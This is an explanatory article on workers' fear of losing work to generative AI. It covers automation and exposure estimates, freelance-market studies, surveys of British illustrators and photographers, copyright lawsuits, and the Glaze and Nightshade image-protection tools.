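# Fear of losing work to AI, from visual artists to mathematicians and researchers

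## Which jobs were thought safe, and how economists measure the threat

Fear of losing work to artificial intelligence is workers' worry that software will do what clients and employers now pay them to do. The present wave began in 2022, when companies released programs that turn a written description into a finished picture. These programs are a form of generative AI, software that produces text, images, code, audio or proofs on request. Illustrators were among the first professionals to worry, followed by writers, then office staff and programmers, and in 2026 mathematicians and other researchers.

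Most people had expected roughly the opposite order. *GenAI and Creative Labor* (2026), an article in the journal *Work and Occupations*, describes a long-standing view that creative work resists automation because it depends on human judgment, interpretation and expression. Many economists also held that view, and in 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, quantified it.

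### The ranking of 2013

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could entirely take over each of 702 American occupations. They used O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists each occupation's tasks and rates the abilities it requires. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first labeled 70 occupations they felt sure about, giving an occupation a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment, with enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. Cashiers and paralegals got a 1, while surgeons and fashion designers got a 0.

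Next they described every occupation by nine O\*NET ratings, chosen to capture what machines were then bad at. Three ratings covered handling objects in awkward places, two covered creativity (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four covered dealing with people, from negotiation to caring for others. A statistical program learned from the 70 labeled occupations how the ratings related to the labels, then estimated the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. Its estimates could contradict the original labels. Waiters, for example, had been labeled not automatable, but the program gave them a probability of 94 percent.

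"The Future of Employment" estimated a 4.2 percent probability of automation for fine artists, a group that included illustrators. The estimate was 3.8 percent for writers and authors, 4.7 for mathematicians and 8.2 for graphic designers, compared with 89 for stonemasons and 99 for telemarketers. Occupations above 70 percent held 47 percent of American jobs. That figure became famous, although the paper did not forecast how many jobs would actually be lost.

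Frey and Osborne thought a machine could produce novel work without much difficulty, and cited AARON, a program whose drawings had hung in galleries around the world. In their view, the obstacle was that someone would have to define what makes a drawing good precisely enough to program it, and people disagree about that and change their minds. The same obstacle applied to automating mathematicians' work, since their job is to develop new principles. They accepted, however, that computers might replace creative scientists in the long run.

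To test the program, the two authors trained it on half of the labeled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score shows that the experts' opinions were consistent, but the test did not measure whether they were right.

Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne recalled that they had "firmly believed" creative tasks would stay safe unless technology made a major leap. Language models made that leap by learning patterns from vast amounts of human writing. Human feedback then steers them toward output people like, so nobody has to write down what makes it good. Frey and Osborne still expected AI to recombine existing ideas more readily than make conceptual breakthroughs, and they thought it would compete with average talent before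 top talent.

### Scoring jobs task by task

By then a different kind of measure had appeared. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, set aside the question of whether a machine could take over a whole job and looked at tasks. A task is one unit of work within a job, such as drafting a contract clause or proving a lemma, and O\*NET lists 19,265 of them. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Each task got one of three labels:

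- E0, no exposure: the model does not save that much time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone is enough.
- E2, exposure with added software: the chatbot alone falls short, but a tool built on top of it, for instance one that searches a company's files, could do it.

Repairing faulty products is E0 because it requires manual work. Negotiating a contract is E2. The raters' instructions also treated research as exposed, giving E1 to the computer scientist's task of using theoretical expertise to create new technology, on the ground that a model can learn theory in training.

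An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. The paper reports it in three versions. The lowest, α, counts only E1 tasks. The highest, ζ, counts E1 and E2 tasks alike. The middle one, β, counts an E2 task as half, since somebody still has to invest in the extra software:

α = E1, β = E1 + 0.5 × E2, ζ = E1 + E2

The human raters gave writers and authors a β of 82.5 percent and a ζ of 100 percent. All of their tasks were therefore E1 or E2, and the 17.5 points missing from β must be half of the E2 share, so 35 percent of the tasks were E2 and 65 percent were E1. If the job had 20 tasks, a chatbot alone would halve the time for 13 of them, and a chatbot with added software would do the same for the other seven.

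Mathematicians also reached a ζ of 100 with the human raters. The team used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, as a second rater, and it put every one of the mathematicians' tasks under E1, a generous rating for the chatbots of early 2023. But mathematicians missed the human raters' top five on β, where fifth place scored 77.8, so those raters can have put at most 56 percent of the tasks under E1.

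The human raters gave web and digital interface designers a ζ of 100. Graphic designers were among the occupations whose scores varied most. Illustrators appear on none of the paper's lists of extremes, and the scoring rules help to explain why. The researchers were assessing language models and counted image generators as added software. An illustrator who only made digital pictures to order would score 0 on α, 50 on β and 100 on ζ, so the result for the first occupation to fear AI depends almost entirely on the formula.

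Set beside the probabilities of 2013, the human raters' ζ scores look like this:

| Occupation | Chance of full automation, 2013 estimate | Share of tasks exposed (ζ), 2023 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | 100% |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | 100% |
| Tax preparers | 99% | 100% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | 0% |
| Stonemasons | 89% | 0% |
| Short-order cooks | 94% | 0% |

One column measures the chance of losing the whole job and the other measures the share of tasks that could be done faster, so the table does not prove that either paper was wrong. Even so, in 2013 the risk fell as pay and education rose, while in 2023 exposure rose with pay. The average β that year was 6 percent in jobs that need little or no preparation and 47 percent in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree. Routine paperwork jobs, such as tax preparer, ranked high both times. Scientists could find some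 comfort in the newer paper, because across all occupations, jobs that rely on science and critical thinking scored lower, while jobs that rely on writing and programming scored higher.

The scores have several weaknesses. The raters knew language models well but knew most of the occupations much less well. People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 about 81 percent of the time, but labels assigned at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 75 percent of the time, because both used the label for only about one task in seven. The raters were also told to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year, limits that later systems have far exceeded.

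The estimated share of jobs exposed also depends heavily on the formula. In the 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science*, 1.8 percent of jobs had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model with a simple interface. Including current and likely future software raised the share to just over 46 percent.

### Why faster work need not mean less work

Exposure covers both automation, in which AI does a task in a person's place, and complementary use, in which it helps a person do the task. Eloundou and colleagues say that their scores do not separate the two, but the distinction tends to get lost when others reuse the scores. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) drew on the same task ratings and reported that 42 percent of jobs are potentially exposed, meaning that generative AI could automate at least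 half of the activities in them. That is a stronger claim than saying AI could halve the time a task takes. Later researchers added records of what people actually use AI for, and called the result observed exposure.

Displacement goes a step beyond exposure: it is the work or jobs people lose because AI does the tasks, whether through dismissal, fewer commissions or fewer hires. A task can be fully exposed without displacing anyone. Court reporters have some of the highest exposure scores, but Richmond (2026) points out in *The AI jobs transition framework* that most jurisdictions still legally require a human to certify the transcript. Exposure scores can also miss jobs that disappear without a machine learning to do their tasks. Frey and Osborne object to counting automatable tasks at all, and give the example of lamplighters, whose job disappeared because electric lighting made it unnecessary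 for anyone to carry a ladder and climb lampposts.

Then there is demand. When a product becomes cheaper people usually buy more of it, and the elasticity of demand says how much more. Suppose that AI halves the hours an illustration takes, and that the price halves with them. With a constant elasticity e, the number of illustrations that clients buy is multiplied by 2^e. Each takes half as long as before, so total hours of work become

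0.5 × 2^e

of what they were. Say illustrators used to make 100 pictures at ten hours each, 1,000 hours in all. At e = 0.5 clients now buy about 141 pictures at five hours each, and the work shrinks to 0.71 of the old total, or 707 hours. At e = 1 they buy 200 and the hours stay the same. At e = 1.5 they buy about 283, and there are 1,414 hours of work, 1.41 times as many as before.

So the same tool, with the same exposure score, can remove almost a third of an occupation's work or add two fifths to it. Nobody has a good measurement of e for illustration. Frey and Osborne suspect that it is low for creative content, because people have no more time to watch films when films get cheaper. Richmond, writing for OpenAI, places graphic designers among the occupations with the most elastic demand. He based that estimate on asking one of OpenAI's own models how buyers would respond to a 10 percent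 price cut, and he calls such figures rough. The two views may be about different buyers, since a shop that has never been able to afford a designer, unlike an audience short of time, might well order a logo at half the price. But buyers may not respond to a price that falls almost to nothing as they would to a 10 percent cut, and Richmond concedes that very steep falls could overwhelm even elastic demand.

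The formula also assumes that illustrators do all the extra work. If clients type the description into the generator themselves, illustrators can lose most of their paid hours even as the number of pictures rises sharply. Competition from newcomers can matter as much. Frey and Osborne compare generative AI to satellite navigation, which made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets nearly worthless. When Uber entered a city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent, but the number of jobs did not fall. Skilled illustrators could likewise keep all their hours but earn less.

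### Separating AI from everything else

These calculations cannot show what has happened to a real occupation. Frey and Osborne described the ideal experiment for finding out, which would compare two identical, closed economies, one with the new technology and one without. Economists can only compare groups within a single economy, usually with a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in a group that AI affects and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar group that AI does not affect.

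In Richmond's figures, for example, unemployment in jobs that the report places at high risk of automation rose by 0.3 points, from 3.3 percent in early 2024 to 3.6 percent in early 2026. In jobs where the report expects less immediate change, it rose by 0.6 points, from 4.5 to 5.1 percent. The difference-in-differences is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 points, so the high-risk group did slightly better than the comparison group, even though its own rise, taken alone, looks like damage from AI.

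The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI, and office workers and builders do not always do so. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates can hurt some trades more than others. Researchers who ignore this may attribute the effects of higher rates to AI, or miss an effect of AI that higher rates have masked.

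The same subtraction gives what economists call a relative decline. If employment grows by 2 percent in exposed jobs and by 5 percent elsewhere, the exposed jobs have fallen three percentage points behind. Slower hiring can open this gap without any layoffs.

Estimates of AI's effect on jobs are often close to zero. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford University, found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, a gap of −0.08 points. Economists call a finding of no clear effect a null result. It can mean that AI had little effect or that the data are too coarse to show one. If the margin of error on that gap were half a point either way, the figures would be consistent with AI having added 0.4 points to unemployment among the most exposed workers.

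Broad averages can also hide a small group in trouble, and SIEPR itself thinks AI may explain part of the poor job market for recent graduates. Freelancers' losses are even harder to see, because an illustrator who loses half of a year's commissions still counts as employed.

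## Visual artists lose commissions and go to court, 2022 to 2026

Three image generators released within months of each other in 2022 alarmed illustrators. They were DALL·E 2 from OpenAI, Midjourney from a San Francisco company of the same name, and Stable Diffusion from Stability AI in London. Users soon found that adding a living artist's name to the typed description produced pictures in that artist's style. The Polish fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski became one of the most requested artists. By December artists were filling ArtStation with placards against AI pictures. ArtStation is a portfolio website popular with concept artists, who design characters and scenery for games and films.

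Artists objected both to competing with image generators and to how companies had built them. The companies trained the generators on billions of captioned pictures collected from the web, mostly without asking the people who made them. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) includes one illustrator's account of trying Midjourney early on and giving it up after learning where the training pictures came from.

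Settling artists' complaints about consent would not stop them from losing commissions. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, says it trained its image generator Firefly on pictures it had the right to use. That may satisfy an artist who cares only about consent, but an illustrator still loses the commission when a client uses Firefly instead.

### What artists report losing

Employment statistics barely capture freelancers' lost commissions, so most of the early evidence comes from surveys, many run by artists' associations. The Society of Authors, a British union whose members include illustrators, surveyed 787 members in early 2024, according to WritersServices. According to downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators*, 26 percent of the illustrators surveyed had already lost work to generative AI.

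In a 2026 survey by the Association of Illustrators, another British body, 46 percent of 549 respondents said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32 percent in 2025. That is a rise of 14 percentage points, or 44 percent, though Corrêa de Brito (2026) calls it 14 percent in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*. The fullest account of the results, *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), from the Beijing daily 新京报, mentions no time limit on the loss. If the question covers any loss since the generators appeared, the share should rise each year even if the pace of new losses is steady.

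The answers also describe how the remaining commissions have changed. 新京报 reports that 62 percent of the illustrators had received AI pictures from clients as part of a brief, 31 percent had been pressed to accept lower fees and 27 percent had to deliver faster. Clients had asked 36 percent to copy, alter or redraw an AI picture. Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026) has an American example, an artist whose client wanted her to remake an AI picture in her own style. She still has a commission, but the client has already decided what to draw, which is normally part of the illustrator's job.

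More than half of the 549 said their illustration income had fallen in the past 12 months, and 22 percent had lost over half of it. The association warned against blaming all of this on AI, because the economy was weak and clients had been squeezing creative budgets for years. Among people who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the sum, over half put the year's loss at £2,500 or more and four in ten at £5,000 or more, so the median loss was between those two figures. Doran gives the 2025 average as £9,262 in *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*. The average is probably much higher than the median because a few large losses raised it.

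Photographers report larger losses. The Association of Photographers, also British, surveyed its roughly 3,000 members for a January 2026 report, and about 600 replied. Of those, 58 percent had lost commissioned work to generative AI, the same share as in 2025, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026). The average reported loss rose from £14,400 to £34,900 per person.

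Some of the numbers around that survey need care:

- The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026), a press release, says that income is "down by 142%". Income cannot fall by more than 100 percent, and 142 percent is the rise in reported losses. The respondents' income actually rose by 10 percent, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*.
- PetaPixel also reports a total loss of £1,012 million. The association counts about 50,000 professional photographers in the UK, and 58 percent of 50,000, times £34,900, is £1,012 million. So the total appears to assume that every photographer in the country resembles the 600 who replied. The losses those 600 reported come to about £12 million.
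- The 2025 baseline is uncertain. Doran, who runs the association, put the share who had lost work at 30 percent in September 2024 and described a rise of "21 per cent" by February 2025. Read as percentage points that makes 51 percent, and read as a proportional rise it makes 36. Neither is 58.

Photographers' incomes and their estimated losses to AI can rise at the same time. Photographers estimate a loss by comparing this year's earnings with what they might have earned without AI, and even in a good year they can lose a big advertising job to an image generator. But nobody can check such an estimate, and it is easy to guess too high.

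Jiang and colleagues checked more carefully who was answering their survey. They recruited 35 artists through flyers at a professional convention and through artists they trusted. The other 343 came through social media and had to show evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio. Of these 378 verified professionals, most of them in North America, 54 percent said generative AI had reduced their income and 43 percent said it had had no effect. One art director had been fired. Seventy-five percent thought AI had made their job or client base less secure, and 90 percent thought it had reduced their opportunities to earn.

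### Who answers a survey about AI

Everyone in these samples chose to take part. An illustrator who has just lost a client to Midjourney has more reason to spend ten minutes on a questionnaire about AI than one who has noticed nothing. In its invitation to *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators listed reduced fees and shorter deadlines as effects of AI before the questions began, and told illustrators that their answers would support campaigning. It also asked unaffected illustrators to respond, but there is no way to know how many did. The survey has no response rate because the association shared it through an open link, and nobody knows how many people saw the link and ignored it.

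For the photographers, one can at least calculate the lowest and highest possible share who lost work. If 58 percent of the 600 respondents did, that is 348 people. If none of the 2,400 members who did not respond lost work, the true share would be 348 out of 3,000, or 12 percent. If all of them did, it would be 92 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range. The usual margin of error, about four points either way for 549 people, assumes a random sample and does not help here.

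Comparing one year with the next is safer than trusting a single year, provided similar people reply both times. Among illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalized group, 60 percent had lost work to AI, compared with 36 percent of the rest. Since the overall rate was 46 percent, about 42 percent of respondents must have belonged to the first group. If only 20 percent had, and both groups' rates were unchanged, the overall rate would have been 41 percent. A change in who responded could therefore account for a third of the rise since 2025 without any more illustrators losing work.

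In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 85 percent of artists never use generative AI in their work and 99 percent dislike it. *The state of the creative industry 2026* (May, 2026) reports that 86 percent of 882 creative professionals surveyed by the design magazine Creative Boom use AI tools. The populations differ, and "AI tools" is a broader term, but the gap is far too wide to treat either sample as representative of visual artists in general. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that theirs is, and they warn that presenting the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace may have attracted people with strong negative views.

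These surveys show that the losses are real and not rare. Around 250 illustrators and 350 photographers in Britain say that a client replaced them with an image generator at least once. Some of them may be wrong about the cause, but other losses go unnoticed because a client who generates a picture has no reason to tell the illustrator they would otherwise have hired.

### The lawsuits

In January 2023 three American artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in a federal court in California. More artists joined the suit later, and the plaintiffs added the video company Runway as a defendant. They argue that the companies infringed copyright by copying their work to train image generators, and they want to represent every artist in the same position.

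Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the first complaint in October 2023 but let the artists rewrite it, and in August 2024 he allowed the claims of direct copyright infringement to go ahead. *A Deep-Research Guidebook for Visual Creatives* (2026) gave September 8, 2026 as the start of the trial, but no trial began that day. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the judge changed the schedule on September 28, 2026 at the artists' request, and the next big hearing is now on September 29, 2027, more than four and a half years after the case began. It will address whether the artists may sue on behalf of other artists and whether the judge can decide any claims without a trial.

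Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London, also in January 2023. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the Stable Diffusion model was itself an illegal copy of Getty's pictures, and that Stability AI had brought this copy into the country. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025 because the model does not store the pictures. The court did find for Getty on a smaller point, holding Stability AI liable for trademark infringement over Getty watermarks that appeared in some generated pictures (Mills 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*).

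Getty's copyright appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Even a win would leave questions unanswered, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests. The largest is whether a company may train AI on British artists' work inside Britain, which Getty no longer asks the court to decide.

Other image owners have also sued. The car-photography company Evox sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt in the summer of 2026 over at least 100,000 photos, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney, and Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that in August they were opposing its attempt to narrow the case. That same month, a judge dismissed a 3D artist's proposed class action against Meta, but the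 artist may try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

After nearly four years of litigation, no court has yet ruled that any of these companies broke copyright law by training on artists' pictures. Book authors' suits have moved faster. If the artists win, they will probably get money for past copying and perhaps license fees, but licensed generators would still compete with them.

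### Hiding pictures and altering them

Some artists try to keep their work out of training data. The photographers' association found that the average number of pictures its members display publicly on their websites had fallen from 14,000 to 9,000 in a year, and it thinks fear of scraping is the most likely reason. (PetaPixel reports a 46 percent drop, but those averages give 36 percent.) Taking pictures down doesn't remove copies that companies have already collected, and it makes photographers harder for clients to find.

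Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago built Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs meant to let artists keep their work online. An image generator first converts a picture's pixels into features, a list of numbers that describe its content and style, and learns from those. The programs exploit this by making tiny changes to many pixels. Chosen together, these changes can alter the features a lot while the picture looks almost the same to a person.

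Glaze, released in March 2023, protects an artist's style. Take a charcoal portrait. Glaze first makes a copy of it in a very different style, say that of Van Gogh. Then it searches for the small pixel changes that bring the portrait's features as close as possible to those of the copy. Write x for the portrait, x′ for the Van Gogh version, Φ for the conversion into features and δ for the pixel changes. Glaze looks for the δ that minimizes

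‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x′)‖²

while keeping the visible difference below a set limit. The artist posts x + δ, which still looks like charcoal. Someone who trains a generator on many such portraits, hoping to copy the artist, gets something closer to Van Gogh. In the developers' tests, which had more than 1,000 artists judging the results, Glaze defeated the copying over 92 percent of the time, and over 85 percent of the time when the copyist tried countermeasures.

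Nightshade, released in January 2024, alters pictures to damage the image generators that train on them. It can give a picture of a dog the features of a cat while the caption remains "dog". A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. The training set holds billions of pictures, but only a small fraction show any one subject, so relatively few altered pictures can corrupt how a generator draws that subject. The developers did this to a version of Stable Diffusion with fewer than 100. They hoped to make scraping without permission risky enough that companies would prefer to pay for licenses.

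Researchers have found ways around both tools. In 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues got around Glaze and similar programs with simple methods, such as enlarging a picture with ordinary upscaling software before training on it. In 2025 another group presented LightShed, a program that detected Nightshade's alterations 99.98 percent of the time and could largely remove them. Once a copyist has downloaded a protected picture, the artist can't improve the protection on that copy, so the copyist can wait for a better way to remove it. The tools can still make careless copying harder. Jiang and colleagues write that too little research has examined how many artists use them and whether they suit artists' needs.

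### Lobbying for consent and payment

British artists have also gone to the government, which in December 2024 proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opts out. Photographers object that they could not realistically opt out for every picture in every place it appears, and 86.8 percent said so in the January survey. They want companies to ask first, and 89.9 percent are not interested in licensing their pictures for training at all.

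On January 29, 2026, associations of illustrators and photographers and groups representing musicians, writers and performers launched the report "Brave New World?" in King's Cross, London's technology district. It draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators and calls for consent, licensing, ethical training data, accountability and payment. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* stresses that the organizations were not rejecting the technology. Beeban Kidron, a filmmaker and member of the House of Lords, wrote the foreword. She had helped defeat the government in several votes on AI and copyright, according to MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* (2026).

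The report's evidence comes largely from members' surveys, which have the weaknesses already described, and one of its claims became stronger as others repeated it. Graphic Competitions' *Justice For Creators In The Age Of Generative AI* describes one in three creative jobs as "lost to AI", while Particle.news' *UK Creatives Unveil AI Report Urging Statutory Licensing* describes them as "at risk", which is a much weaker claim. The report's evidence on consent is stronger. In the illustrators' 2026 survey, 98 percent wanted companies to get permission before training on copyrighted pictures, and a majority that large is unlikely to depend much on who responded.

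### Selling human work

Other artists use the absence of AI as a selling point. Jiang and colleagues heard from an illustrator whose clients come partly because the illustrator avoids AI, and from a printmaker who says the flood of AI pictures "just brought me more customers". Many conventions ban AI work from their artists' stalls, and publishers tend to be stricter about AI than advertisers. Cedric Hohnstadt, an illustrator with some 30 years of experience, writes in *Is AI Killing Illustration?* that he had four clients in a single year who had tried AI first and disliked the result. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection* describes illustrators and agencies that did well in 2025 because clients wanted pictures that looked handmade.

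Clients can also have legal reasons to hire a person. The US Copyright Office does not register works made entirely by AI, and Mills notes that the Supreme Court left this position in place in March 2026. A company that wants exclusive rights to its mascot may therefore prefer to pay a person to draw it.

The size of this market is hard to estimate. Most of the 150 Americans surveyed by Béchard and Kreiman in *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* disliked the idea of AI-generated art, but people who dislike it may still not be willing to pay an illustrator. Artists who sell human-made work also have to prove that they made it themselves. One artist in the study by Jiang and colleagues now records the making of most pieces, for fear of being falsely accused of using AI.

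### Artists who use AI

Many visual artists use AI and say it helps them. Adobe's *How Creatives Are Thinking About AI* (2026) covered nearly 2,000 people in the US, the UK and Japan. The largest group, at 41 percent, was open to AI but not fully convinced, yet 86 percent of that group said AI had been positive for their work overall. Photographers gave similar answers in VSCO's *Photographers + AI* (2026), a survey of 401 professionals and hobbyists. PetaPixel's *Nearly 90% of Surveyed Working Photographers Are Using AI* (2026) reports that nearly half of those who earn money from photography feel positive about AI and only 4 percent have never used it. Adobe and VSCO sell software to artists and photographers, so their findings call for the same caution as the associations' surveys.

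Much of this use has little to do with generating pictures. Digital Camera World's *Study shows 83% of photographers use AI* notes that the figure in its title is not the share who use generative AI. Photographers especially want tools that edit a whole batch of pictures in their own style or help with pricing and proposals. These tools can save a wedding photographer time at the computer, but the couple still needs a photographer. The few artists in the study by Jiang and colleagues who chose to use image generators mostly mentioned using them for small tasks, such as extending the edge of a picture in Photoshop.

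The benefits may also be uneven. *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (Foley, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of creatives used AI, with higher use among those who could "afford to take the risk".

Nearly all the creatives in the survey that May describes use AI, but only 10 percent call its overall effect on the industry positive, while 58 percent call it mixed and 28 percent negative. May thinks they adopted it because they felt they had to. Competition may explain that pressure. The first designer to work twice as fast can take on more clients or go home early, but once everyone works twice as fast, clients expect lower prices and shorter deadlines, and a designer who refuses the tools falls behind.

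Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) argues that AI is moving creative work around instead of replacing it, citing a six-month rise in American job postings for creative professionals. But job postings leave out most of the one-off commissions that illustrators and photographers say they are losing.

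## How far AI has cut creative work, 2023 to 2026

Online freelance marketplaces provide evidence that does not depend on who answers a survey. On sites such as Upwork, clients post jobs, such as designing a logo or writing a product description, and freelancers from many countries bid for them. The sites record each post's date and the skills the client wants, so economists can count jobs before and after ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022.

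### What clients stopped asking for

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, and they differ mainly in which work they treat as unaffected by AI. In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) analyzed about 1.2 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 and used data entry, video and audio work as the comparison group. In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) compared 13 kinds of freelance work with construction design, which they thought ChatGPT had barely affected.

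Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than three million job posts into 116 groups by the skills they required. Using a language model, they judged that a non-expert could do the work with AI in 12 groups, mostly writing and translation. They judged that AI would speed up an expert in another 59 groups and make little difference in the remaining 45, which they used as the comparison group.

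| Study | Writing and translation | Visual work |
|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Writing −30% | Graphic design −18%, 3D modeling −16% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Business writing −24% | Photography +29% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Blog writing −20%, Western European translation −23% | Part of the comparison group |

All figures are changes relative to each study's comparison group, within eight to eleven months of ChatGPT's release or, for design and 3D modeling, after the image generators came out. Writing jobs fell by a fifth to a third in every study, even though the comparison groups were very different. Teutloff and colleagues found the steepest drops in formulaic work, with "About us" pages down 59 percent and real-estate copy down 52 percent. Jobs expected to last up to three weeks accounted for most of the decline. Meanwhile, job posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled,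 and machine-learning work grew by 24 percent.

A relative drop can be much larger than the actual one. In the same study, posts in the 12 replaceable groups fell by 24 percent relative to the comparison group, but that group had grown by 17 percent. Multiplying 1.17 by 0.76 gives 0.89, so the replaceable groups actually shrank by about 11 percent. (The paper says 7, because it adds the two percentages.)

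The evidence on pictures is weaker. A 2024 draft by Demirci and colleagues contains the averages behind the 18 percent drop in graphic design, expressed as logarithms of weekly posts in each country. After the image generators came out, the average for design fell by 0.36. It also fell by 0.25 for data entry, 0.14 for video and 0.07 for audio, or 0.153 on average. The difference-in-differences is therefore

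−0.36 − (−0.153) = −0.207

and e^−0.207 is 0.81, a drop of about 19 percent, close to the published figure. With data entry as the only comparison, the drop would be 10 percent. With audio alone it would be 25.

These averages also give a country with a handful of posts as much weight as the United States. Pooling all the posts shrinks the drop in design to about 1 percent relative to the three comparison groups combined. Graphic design rose from 22.2 to 24.3 percent of the posts in the sample, while the comparison groups rose from 12.2 to 13.5 percent. The same calculation for writing still gives a drop of about 29 percent. AI probably did reduce freelance design work in some countries by mid-2023, but the reduction is barely visible in the worldwide total.

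The other two studies cannot answer the question. Teutloff and colleagues put illustration and graphic design in the unaffected group because ChatGPT could not generate images when it came out, although other image generators were already available. If those generators slowed the growth of design work, the comparison group grew less than it would have without them, and the true loss in writing was larger than the estimate.

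The 29 percent rise in photography found by Qiao and colleagues is suspicious, since a chatbot doesn't take pictures. Nine of the 11 markets for which the study could count all completed jobs grew relative to construction design. Construction design may have had a bad year, perhaps because of high interest rates. That would exaggerate the gains elsewhere and hide part of the loss in writing.

In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee studied Pixiv, a site for sharing anime- and manga-style art. After a major image generator launched, illustrators who did not adopt AI posted fewer pictures. Comic artists were less affected, since the pictures in a comic have to match in style.

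Lin reports in *Hiding From Generative AI* that digital artists on DeviantArt published 21 percent fewer works than makers of physical crafts after the site added its own AI image generator. But the site had also begun to include members' art in training data by default. Artists may have posted less to keep their work out of that data, so the drop in uploads doesn't show how many commissions they lost.

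### Fewer posts, fewer contracts, lower earnings

Freelancers' contracts fell much less than job posts did. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes research on Upwork by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou. After ChatGPT came out, freelancers in text work that AI could do, such as proofreading, signed about 2 percent fewer contracts and earned about 5 percent less per month. Image generators had effects of the same size on freelancers such as graphic designers. The declines were still growing when the data ended, six to eight months after each release.

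A 2 percent drop in contracts and a 30 percent drop in posts can both be right. On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, as few as a quarter of posts led to a hire. If clients who were unsure about hiring were the first to try ChatGPT instead, posts would fall much faster than contracts. The measures also cover different platforms and kinds of work. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) estimates that the markets it covers lost 31.5 percent of their monthly transaction value. Freelancers left those markets more slowly than clients did, so more freelancers competed for each job.

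In the Upwork research, freelancers with the best records lost more contracts and earnings than others in the same occupation, possibly because AI let weaker competitors deliver similar quality at a lower price. Similarly, Qiao and colleagues found that experienced translators seemed more likely to leave the market than newer ones.

Qiao and colleagues report that translators' earnings fell by 30 percent and that web developers' rose by 66 percent, but the direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The freelancers in these markets took no job in about four months out of five, so many of the monthly earnings figures are zero. Because zero has no logarithm, researchers usually add a small amount to every figure before taking logarithms, and the estimated percentage then depends on the amount they add.

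### Why the same chatbot helped some freelancers

Qiao and colleagues offer a simple model of why ChatGPT might help web developers while hurting translators. AI lowers a freelancer's costs, but it also lets clients do the work themselves. Let a be the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, from 0 to 1. If a job costs a freelancer c to do without AI, it costs (1 − a)c with it. The highest price any client would pay, S(a), falls as AI improves. When freelancers with equal costs compete, the number of jobs each one gets is proportional to

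S(a) − (1 − a)c

If c is 60 and S(a) is 100 − 90a², the expression equals 40 without AI. It rises to 50 when AI can do a third of the tasks, returns to 40 at two thirds, and drops to 10 when AI can do everything. The peak is the paper's inflection point, after which improvements in AI reduce freelancers' work instead of increasing it.

They tested this by measuring the effect of the original ChatGPT and then the additional effect of GPT-4, released in March 2023. Under the model, a market that first loses from AI cannot then gain from a better version, and none of the 13 markets did. But only translation, business writing and language tutoring lost at first, so only those three could have contradicted the model. If a coin toss had decided whether GPT-4 helped or hurt each of them, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance that none gained.

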